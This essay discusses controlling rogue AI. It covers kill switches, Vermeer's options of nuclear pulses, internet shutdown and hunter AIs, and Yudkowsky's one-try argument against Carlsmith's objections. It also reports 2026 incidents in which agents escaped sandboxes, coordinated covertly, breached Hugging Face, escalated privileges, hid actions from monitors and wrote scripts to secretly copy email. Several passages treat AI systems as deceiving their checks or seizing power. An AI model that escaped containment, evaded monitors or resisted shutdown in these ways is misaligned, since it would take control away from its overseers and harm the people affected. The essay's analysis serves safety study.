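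More precise switches also help. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which the software firm Salesforce owns. It lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though this is the seller's own claim.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, where somebody still has to find out whether the payment went through. The article also cites August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which says that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, as well as stopping the agents'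 own processes.

Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

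The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it may not apply to a system that escapes before its developer releases it. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, which seems slow if the department is supposed to stop the incident, not just investigate it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

### Copies on other people's machines

A developer's own switch can't reach copies that someone has stolen, the developer has published, or the system has made of itself. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that people can intervene at several levels, including chips, data centres, networks and software, and that different organisations control each level. A company can block a customer who misuses its model, but stopping an agent that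 has escaped unnoticed may require broader measures by several organisations at once.

To give the right order, people have to know where the incident is coming from, what would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them. Afterwards, somebody has to check that it worked. Hunt's team in *The Final Reckoning* skips most of this by luring the Entity into one place.

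Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be too late to reach every copy. According to If Anyone Builds It, an AI smarter than people would hide its plans, as the one-try argument predicts, and its developer might not notice when it became capable of escaping. By the time the operators noticed an escape attempt, the AI could already have code running elsewhere on the internet, perhaps in a hostile state's data centre or as smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

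This claim is about a system that is better at escaping than its developer is at watching, and the writers don't measure how close such a system is. The September incident at OpenAI is some evidence against the claim for present models, because the monitor caught the breach. But the record can include only attempts that somebody noticed, so it would look the same whether there had been no others or all the others had succeeded unnoticed.

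*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants acted as the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. According to RAND's full account, they learned only about a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems around the world. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

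The organisers wrote that much spread into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that it is likely. It is better evidence about the assumption in films that people notice in time. The participants knew at once that something was wrong but still didn't know what to switch off.

If each copy sets up one more every day, one copy becomes 2⁷ = 128 after a week. If investigators then find and stop three quarters of the copies after each day's doubling, the number halves daily and is down to one in another week. If they stop 60 per cent, it falls by a fifth each day and takes about three weeks to reach one. If they stop fewer than half, it keeps growing. Real copies of a large model need scarce chips, so their growth would slow sooner or later. People wouldn't have to catch every copy at once, as the Avengers must with Ultron's robots, provided that the remaining copies couldn't do anything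 irreversible in the meantime.

### Nuclear pulses, a dead internet and hunter AIs

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, comes closest to seriously testing the film endings. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, that it poses an imminent catastrophic threat, and that it might survive without people to maintain it. He then looks for weapons that could work worldwide and that the United States could use alone and at short notice.

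One is a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. A warhead exploding high above the ground produces a brief electric field that drives a surge of voltage through wires and circuits. The field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long picks up 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, which could destroy the small components connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field to a tenth, which reduces the voltage to 50. Large computing centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, and Vermeer thinks nobody could know how a pulse would affect them without setting off a real one.

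A single explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area weakly. The field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. The United States would need about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land at that strength, and 1,500 to cover all of it. Vermeer uses the tenth only as an illustration. The explosions also could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long.

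The pulse would wreck power grids that people might need more than a well-prepared AI would, especially if the AI could restore itself from back-ups. It would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer points out that if people know where the AI is running, they can cut the power there with much less damage. The pulse would therefore be useful mainly when they don't know, which is also when they would need the most warheads.

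The next option is to shut down the internet, which would stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Target | Method | Main obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing between networks | The largest carriers stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send data | Most of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and smaller networks could set up other routes |
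| The system that translates website names into numerical addresses | The 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers shut them down | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and software can use numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Crews disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, and satellites and private links would remain |

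The domain name system is probably the easiest target, because nine of the twelve operators are based in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. But it is also the target a capable machine could most easily do without, since names exist for people's convenience. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but some routes would survive.

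None of Vermeer's methods would remove a copy that is already running, and none could shut only the AI out of the internet, as Vision does in *Age of Ultron*. People would then have to hunt down the copies without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled without it too.

The last option is to send software after the AI. Vermeer credits his colleague Edward Geist with the idea of "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves from computer to computer and adapt as they go. They would use up computing power on pointless calculations so that the rogue AI couldn't use it. Ideally people could switch them off after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the off switch and use it first.

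A hunter AI would instead track down copies and delete them. It would need enough freedom to defeat an opponent with no restrictions while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that no system could do both. A hunter would have one advantage, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. The Machine in *Person of Interest* is a fictional hunter AI.

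Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls it highly speculative. He suggests using the three in layers, with the pulse as a last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't defeat an AI that had spread worldwide, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore imperative.

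The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. It also leaves out missile strikes on power stations and computing centres, which would be hard to carry out globally. These omissions matter because engineers mostly recommend local measures against film machines. If many governments agreed beforehand to cut power to their large data centres on the same day, that might work much better than any of Vermeer's three options, and he accepts that preparation could open up other responses. His paper is strong evidence against a rescue that one country improvises at the last moment, which is roughly what most films show, but much weaker evidence against a response that many countries have prepared together.

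Some researchers want to prepare by building controls into the chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a fresh signal from the authorities each minute. Axios describes a similar 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid licence. If a stolen copy was running on such chips, either scheme could stop it without anyone having to find it.

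The authorities could also switch off everyone else's computing, so whoever controlled the signal would hold a great deal of power and become an obvious target for attack. According to the think tank, the current technology needs better protection against sophisticated attackers, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require the technology in every such chip. Any chips sold before that agreement would still work without permission, and a rogue system would presumably look for those first.

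## Is there only one try?

People usually improve switches, monitors and emergency plans by watching them fail and fixing the fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that with a sufficiently capable AI, the failure that mattered most would leave nobody alive to fix it. His 2022 *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute hosts a later version. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, makes the case to general readers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, one of the book's three parts is a science-fiction story about how the disaster might happen.

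### The argument in four premises

1. Some AI system, or several together, will gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will use its advantage.
3. Nobody will be able to undo the result.
4. Success in aligning weaker systems does not guarantee success with that one.

If all four are true, people must give that system the right goals using only what they learned from systems that never had such an advantage.

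Yudkowsky expects some system to get that far because of competition. Chips are widespread and researchers keep publishing better methods, so he thinks that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A company that builds only a weak, safe system doesn't remove the danger, because somebody else will build a stronger one. The claim that a misaligned system would use its advantage rests on the same reasoning as the example of the chess robot that tries to stay on, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no opponents.

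Much of the list is about why success with weaker systems might not carry over to stronger ones. Developers cannot train a model on output that kills them, so they have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and hope that it behaves well where mistakes would be dangerous. A more capable system also has options that earlier ones lacked, and an AI too weak to defeat its developers never has to choose whether to do so.

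Some problems may also appear late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well to deceive its makers. If nobody knows when this will arise relative to the other problems, a neutral guess puts it in the middle, so about half of the other problems would first appear in systems that can already hide them. This estimate only reflects ignorance about the timing, and more recent evidence is mixed. Models in experiments already mislead people, so researchers can study deception while it is fairly harmless. But if deception comes early, even more of the other problems will first appear in systems capable of it.

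*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces the 2025 book's online material, which calls the two situations Before and After. Developers have to align an AI Before, while it can't yet kill them or resist correction. The alignment then has to hold After, when a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could kill everyone if it preferred to.

Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, for instance if they could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything. The hero of *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* can retry in roughly this way. In the version on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky also says he would accept a powerful AI that did one hugely useful task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods fall far short of even that standard.

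### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that the possibility of a mistake nobody survives is not alarming in itself. Drinking a bottle of water is a critical try, because someone killed by poison in it could not learn from the mistake, but bottled water almost never contains deadly poison. Critical tries are worrying only if failure is reasonably likely and people cannot learn enough from lower-stakes cases to make it unlikely.

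Carlsmith explains that once AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, people are safe only if it chooses not to use that advantage. They may not know when this has happened. It may also happen more than once, since developers could go on to build an even more capable system with the same advantage.

### What a retry is worth

Suppose a plan for defeating a rogue AI has a 30 per cent chance of working each time somebody tries it. The probability that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 83 per cent.

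Repeated attempts at the same plan are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the plan cannot work because it rests on a mistaken idea about the machine, and that otherwise each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success. A single attempt then succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Five attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or just under 50 per cent, and more attempts could never raise it above 50 per cent.

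The chance that the plan can work at all falls from 50 to 29 per cent after one failure, and to about 1 per cent after five. A sensible team would change its plan long before then. If it used a new and unrelated plan for each attempt, each with the same 30 per cent chance, its chance of at least one success in five attempts would return to 83 per cent.

Film heroes who regroup usually change their plan. The Mitchells fail to upload a shutdown code, then drop a phone into a glass of water instead. Changing the plan is much better than trying the same upload five times, but it works only because they survive the first failure. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of success and each failure had an even chance of killing them, they would succeed within five attempts only 46 per cent of the time. In the one-try argument, the first failure is always fatal, so having other plans makes no difference.

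The heroes need to succeed only once, but if the developers of increasingly capable AI face a series of critical tries, they have to succeed at every one. Ten independent tries with a 95 per cent chance each would all succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

### Will any system gain a decisive advantage?

According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the 2025 book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

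Whether a takeover could succeed depends on how power is distributed. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage:

| Kind | What it means | How people might avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over by working together, and is able to work together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and keep them from coordinating |
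| Short-term correlation | If a group of agents all sought power within a short period, even separately, people would lose control | Very hard, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Notice and correct each attempt before they add up |

He thinks people may be able to prevent a unilateral advantage and should try. Power could stay spread over many AI systems, companies and governments, and defences could improve as fast as attacks. No single machine could then win, however capable it was. Stories in which a friendly AI beats a hostile one, such as *Person of Interest*, rely on a simple version of this idea.

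But the defenders may have to be AI systems too. People might need a superintelligent security system to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to supervise an assistant whose work they can't understand. If the systems restraining the hacker joined it, they could take over. Carlsmith thinks this is likely, but not certain, if development continues unchecked. People could also use AI tools that pursue no goals of their own, or technology whose safety they can verify. The agents might also lack a private channel for making a plan.

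Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, expects superintelligent systems to negotiate a deal that suits them all better than sparing the Earth. His more basic objection is that a plan that relies on several such systems would itself get only one try, because everyone would be dead if it failed.

The argument that there may be no second chance is right about total failure, but an arrangement of many AI systems can also fail in part. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping in one country and another, independently, in a second country. People may have regained control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they may not have if it comes a few days after. A war, a natural disaster or another agent's rebellion could also tempt many agents to act at once. Spreading power among many systems therefore gives people more chances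 to recover, as long as the attempts don't happen at the same time.

### Would a misaligned system use its advantage?

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* allows that a misaligned AI with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway, if it expected more powerful systems to come later and thought this was its best shot. If waiting would leave it only a 3 per cent chance of ever succeeding, attacking now would serve its goals better, and nine times out of ten people would defeat it and learn from the attempt. This is probably the best explanation a writer could give for a film's AI attacking too soon.

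The same discussion argues that an early attempt would still leave people ignorant about a system that could take over with 95 per cent confidence. Yudkowsky compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. An honest person would return the ten dollars, but so would a thief waiting for the billion.

The comparison is a good objection to inferring good motives from good behaviour under supervision. It is less convincing as a reason to expect theft, because many people would return the billion. A system may also be misaligned in a minor way that gives it no reason to seize power. The premise is most plausible for a system that pursues long-term goals and cares very little about what people want.

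### Could anyone undo the result?

Some critics think "first try" is the wrong name. Today's AI systems are already fairly general but nowhere near able to disempower humanity, so developers have had many attempts at aligning general AI and will have more before any system outmatches everyone else. On this view, the system that ended human control would be the last try in a long series. It would also not be entirely humanity's own try, because earlier AI systems would have done much of the work of building it.

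"First try" and "last try" can describe the same event. It is the last try if people fail, and the first of however many follow if they succeed. "Last" makes it sound well rehearsed and "first" makes it sound unpractised, but neither name is evidence of whether the practice was any good.

The one-try argument is about a failure after which nobody could repair anything. Critics also point out that nobody can take back the internet or electricity, so AI is hardly unusual in being irreversible. That is true of adopting AI, but people can still repair a power grid when it fails.

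People could presumably survive some mistakes even with a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky accepts this. His argument requires only one mistake that is severe enough. That makes the premise hard to dispute, because a system that has used a decisive strategic advantage has, by definition, disempowered the people who would have to stop it.

### Do lessons from weaker systems carry over?

The most important disagreement is about how much people can learn before the critical try. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accused Yudkowsky of blurring the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Carlsmith likewise stresses that people can learn from failures they survive, for instance by catching an AI trying to take over.

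In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky answers that people can learn a good deal and still not learn enough. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France started building in 1929. The French had learned from the First World War, and he thinks the forts would easily have won it for them. But earlier battles had not taught them what they needed to know about the Ardennes. French commanders expected the forest to hold up an invasion for at least three days, and probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In 1940, the German army came through it faster than they had planned for, and France fell.

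The example shows that experience can mislead people, but not how often it does. In the discussion below the essay, the researcher Sam Marks accepts that each level of AI capability brings some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but he expects preparation with weaker systems to reduce that risk substantially. Another commenter, drawing on Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, argues that nothing is truly unique, so anyone who predicts a sudden break between one AI system and the next has to explain why. Neither side has measured how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over to stronger ones. They can measure this between today's models, but the most important comparison involves a system that does not exist yet.

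### Getting it right the first time

People sometimes get a complex project right at the first attempt. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example and says engineers generally manage this by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds that engineers don't need to build the same bridge a hundred times to know it will be safe. It also mentions the first nuclear weapon, whose designers knew before detonating it that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

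Yudkowsky's counterexample is the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked slowly into the feed lines during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

Nuclear weapons provide a counterexample too. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which designers expected to yield 6 megatons but which yielded 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths. Weapons scientists had correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but they underestimated the size of this later one by a factor of two and a half.

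All these engineers had a good theory of what they were building, but AI researchers have a much weaker one. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* expects their theory to improve before AGI arrives, because companies that understand their models will build better products. It also argues that people don't have to be cleverer than an AI if they control the conditions, just as a simple program can always force a draw at noughts and crosses. The program can do this because the game has very few positions and nobody can change the rules. An AI agent on the internet has far more moves, and some of them may change the conditions that people thought they controlled.

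### Catching and correcting misalignment

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) presents the most practical version of the objection. It is named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Because training could produce a misaligned model, the plan is designed to detect misalignment and correct it. Developers audit the model several times during training, using different methods, including tools that examine its internal workings. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause and retrain from an earlier stage. They keep monitoring after release and are prepared to repeat the process.

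Anthropic has used this approach on a small scale. Tests on partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7 showed cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

Suppose a developer has six independent checks and each catches half of all misaligned models. The chance that all six miss a misaligned model is 1/64, or about 1.6 per cent. If half of all training runs produce a misaligned model, a model that passes every check is misaligned about 1.5 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of runs do, the figure rises to 23 per cent, because far fewer of the models being checked are good. The value of the checks therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which the two sides dispute. The checks are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that can fool one of them may be able to fool several.

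Anthropic acknowledges that each time developers retrain a model because it failed a check, they put some pressure on it to pass, which it could do without becoming aligned. With only two or three kinds of check, a handful of rounds could be enough to produce a model that evades them. The plan also covers only early AGI, at about the level of human experts. Systems that are much better at reasoning may evade the checks in ways that no human tester would think of. Anthropic hopes that by then, AI at the level of human experts will be doing much of the safety research. The plan is therefore a reason for optimism about the systems that come before the first critical try, but it helps with that try only if those systems turn out to be trustworthy and useful.

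Correction can also go wrong. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander. In November 1982, engineers radioed it a software update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Retraining that accidentally taught a model to hide its intentions from its monitors would be a similar mistake.

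### The warning shots of 2026

The events of 2026 are the best available evidence on whether people get a second chance and what they do with it. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers that should have had no internet access. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a covert message board. Some of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

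Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", which is accurate because the harm was real and people recovered from it.

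This supports the people who expect to learn from smaller failures. OpenAI was able to stop training, investigate and strengthen its defences. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose own agents had taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests, also paused some of its training. The agents also exposed themselves by breaking into a well-known company just to do better in a test, which a system waiting until it could defeat humanity would hardly have done.

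But the agents do not seem to have been seeking power, so the incident is weak evidence of how a system with long-term goals would behave. It does show that agents can find a way to communicate even when their developers try to keep them apart, which weakens one of Carlsmith's defences against a coordinated takeover.

Film heroes generally take the first failure seriously, but OpenAI missed earlier chances to learn and apparently took the problem seriously only after the larger Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate.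 The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

People could recover mainly because the agents were too weak to prevent it. OpenAI discovered suspicious activity eight days after the attack began, so a system that could do something irreversible in a week would have had time. CBS News describes a separate incident in which agents gave themselves greater privileges in OpenAI's own systems and attacked its internal networks more than once. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that studied the Hugging Face attack, did not evaluate that incident because it fell outside the period their data covered.

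OpenAI's first round of fixes did not prevent the September breach, in which a model contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. The company expects to have to pause training again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, 2026).

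The September pause lasted eleven days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* explains that OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It offers the fairly modest assurance that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

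Retries should work this way, with people looking for failures on purpose, fixing them and looking again. But outsiders have also found problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

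Other developers' models have caused trouble since then. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics benchmark. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian report, says that a company called Trajectory Labs had asked the agents for the answers to problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch, found the real server's address and connected to it again. Epoch's staff saw the activity and set up a channel for the agents to write to them. Trajectory Labs says that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

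On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. If so, a safety measure created a new fault, as the Viking update did. The same article cites Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The rise is small, and some of it may come from better reporting.

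Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even that would be a warning shot by the definition used here if people could recover from it, though a far more expensive one.

International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), which reports his warning, also describes outages that hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and JPMorgan Chase in November. The Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, although he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. Investigators traced the outages to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. People can learn from a warning shot only if they recognise it, and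 in July OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until six days after a real attack had ended.

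## What a victory ending can teach about control

Viewers of *I, Robot* know that VIKI is fictional, but they might still remember a more general idea that the plot relies on, for instance that a computer in charge of thousands of robots has a core that a person can reach. Christopher Noessel, who writes Sci-fi Interfaces, calls such lessons "takeaways", meaning the strategic imperatives that a show implies, or roughly what people should do if the world worked as it does in the story. In his *Untold AI* project, he asks whether those are the lessons people need.

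A viewer could draw at least four lessons about control from a victory ending. A film has to assume all of them, and hardly any character states them.

### People can win back control late

In most victory endings, the machine has nearly won when the heroes defeat it. A viewer may remember that the heroes won from a position that looked hopeless, and then expect real people to recover from a bad position too.

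That expectation makes prevention look less worthwhile. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance that an AI escapes human control from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Someone who thinks people would recover from four escapes in five, about the survival rate in Boyd's tally of films, expects the measure to reduce the risk of disaster by 0.05 × 0.2, or one percentage point. Someone who thinks people would recover from only one in ten expects a reduction of 4.5 points, and so values the measure four and a half times as highly, even though both agree on how much it reduces the chance of escape.

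However, films rarely present a late recovery as likely. *The Final Reckoning* puts the odds at one in a trillion, and a viewer who takes those odds seriously should conclude that the characters acted far too late. People have also recovered late in reality, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, but the agents there were too weak to stop them.

### The machine has one weak point

HAL's core and the drive that traps the Entity both suggest that an AI is an object in a place. Viewers who drive can tell that a car chase is unrealistic, but most have never been inside a data centre, so they have little to compare HAL's core with. When they hear about a dangerous AI, they may picture somebody walking up to it and pulling the plug, but Axios points out that a very capable system has no single plug.

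Viewers who have broken a phone and found their messages on the new one know that a service can outlive a device. Some films also contradict the lesson that destroying an AI's core defeats it. The last act of *Terminator 3*, for example, depends on Skynet having no core. The picture of a computer as a machine in one place was reasonable in 1968, and it still roughly describes a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

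### A few brave people matter more than institutions

The heroes are usually a small team working around the authorities. In *Terminator 3*, a general activates Skynet, and in *The Final Reckoning*, the CIA director turns up with armed men to take the Entity for himself. A viewer who sees organisations cause the trouble and individuals fix it may conclude that safety depends on having the right person present, and that inspections and rules don't help much.

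This is partly because films favour action over ideas. *Science Fiction*, an essay on the genre hosted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, cites *The Thing* (1951). In the film's source novella, people need complicated scientific reasoning to defeat an alien that keeps changing form. In the film, American soldiers fight what the essay calls a giant, blood-sucking carrot. Years of committee work on a testing standard would be even harder to film than scientific reasoning.

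The heroes depend on institutions more than this lesson suggests. Hunt needs the US Navy to reach the sunken submarine, and the world survives partly because a president refuses to launch. The films may be meant to praise courage, which real institutions also need. Two OpenAI employees reportedly showed that courage when they warned executives before the Hugging Face attack, but the warning made little difference because nobody had to act on it.

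### Danger announces itself

Ultron explains its plans, and VIKI puts robots on the streets. The audience can usually tell from ominous music and red lights which machine to fear before the characters know. A viewer could learn from this that a dangerous AI looks dangerous, and so feel safe with one that is polite and useful. Under the one-try argument, this is the most harmful of the four lessons, because a person who expects a visible warning will wait for it.

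Many fictional machines lie, but the audience nearly always finds out. HAL in *2001* speaks gently and pretends that everything is in order, and Ava in *Ex Machina* deceives Caleb until she escapes. If nobody ever discovered the deception, including the viewers, the film would look exactly like one about a helpful machine. So viewers learn that an AI may lie, but also that the lie will be discovered by the end of the film.

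Real systems sometimes give themselves away, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. A system that could work out when hiding would help it would be less likely to reveal itself.

### What viewers already know

A good defence of the ending itself is that most people know beforehand that the hero of a big-budget film will probably win. If studios would end their films in victory whether or not real people could beat such a machine, a sensible viewer won't take the victory as evidence about real AI.

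It is less convincing for background assumptions. Viewers recognise a last-second rescue as a convention because they have seen hundreds in all kinds of films. They may not recognise the single core or the early show of hostility as conventions, because those look like facts about computers. The director Sophie Barthes told Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, that AI feels very abstract, so writers try to humanise the stories and make accurate information digestible without lecturing. A viewer who doesn't know the technology can't tell which details a writer changed to do this.

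The films also teach that such machines are dangerous. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, credits HAL with giving people the idea that machines may one day become too intelligent to control. Yet in the film one man switches HAL off by hand, which suggests that people can remember the rebellion and forget how it ended.

Noessel's comparison of fiction with expert advice supports the same defence. He collected manifestos about AI, listed their recommendations, and matched them with the takeaways from films and series. "AI will seek to subjugate us" is among the most common takeaways. Sci-fi Interfaces matches it with two recommendations, to make sure AI does not do what people don't want and to align the goals of any AGI with human goals. Films and series covered 22 of the 49 recommendations.

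This method credits a story for its warning regardless of how the story ends. *The Terminator* and a film in which a caretaker unplugs the machine in five minutes could both count towards the advice on alignment. *Untold AI video*, a mock awards ceremony based on the project, does penalise bad lessons. A film gains a point for each match with expert advice and loses five for perpetuating a distracting myth. The organisers then multiply the total by the film's rating on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, so good reviews make a negative score worse. The score decides prizes and was presumably never meant to measure what viewers learn.

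The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang told Stone that he doesn't find the argument for AI turning on humanity plausible at all. He thinks people who make it are attributing to AI the growth-at-all-costs values of Silicon Valley founders. If he is right, the misleading part of these films is the rebellion, and the unrealistic rescue does little harm because the danger isn't real.

Victory endings can also be defended because they offer hope, and people who believe they have already lost may not bother to try. skluug, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the history of asteroid preparedness. Astronomers saw a comet hit Jupiter, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* followed, and the films' success coincided with lasting support from both American parties for work on the asteroid threat. In both films, astronauts blow up the object threatening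 humanity, although in *Deep Impact* a smaller piece still kills millions. These rescues evidently didn't persuade politicians to rely on a last-minute mission instead of preparing.

This is one case, and a real impact came before the films. Asteroid preparation is also easier to explain, because an asteroid doesn't hide or respond to what people do. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

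### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

People who warn about AI have often complained about the *Terminator* films. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast that the image of robots that loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk, because listeners find it ridiculous. In 2018, Yudkowsky criticized journalists for putting a picture of the Terminator on every article.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, had the same experience. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls that every early article about its AI work "had a Terminator in it". She thinks the image makes people expect a scheming, malevolent machine, whereas real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent.

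skluug thinks the complaint gets the films wrong. Skynet doesn't hate anyone and attacks because it sees people as a threat, which is the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot with missiles. In skluug's view, the films and the real concern share two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Advocates who deny the likeness and then describe machines killing everyone sound either confused or evasive.

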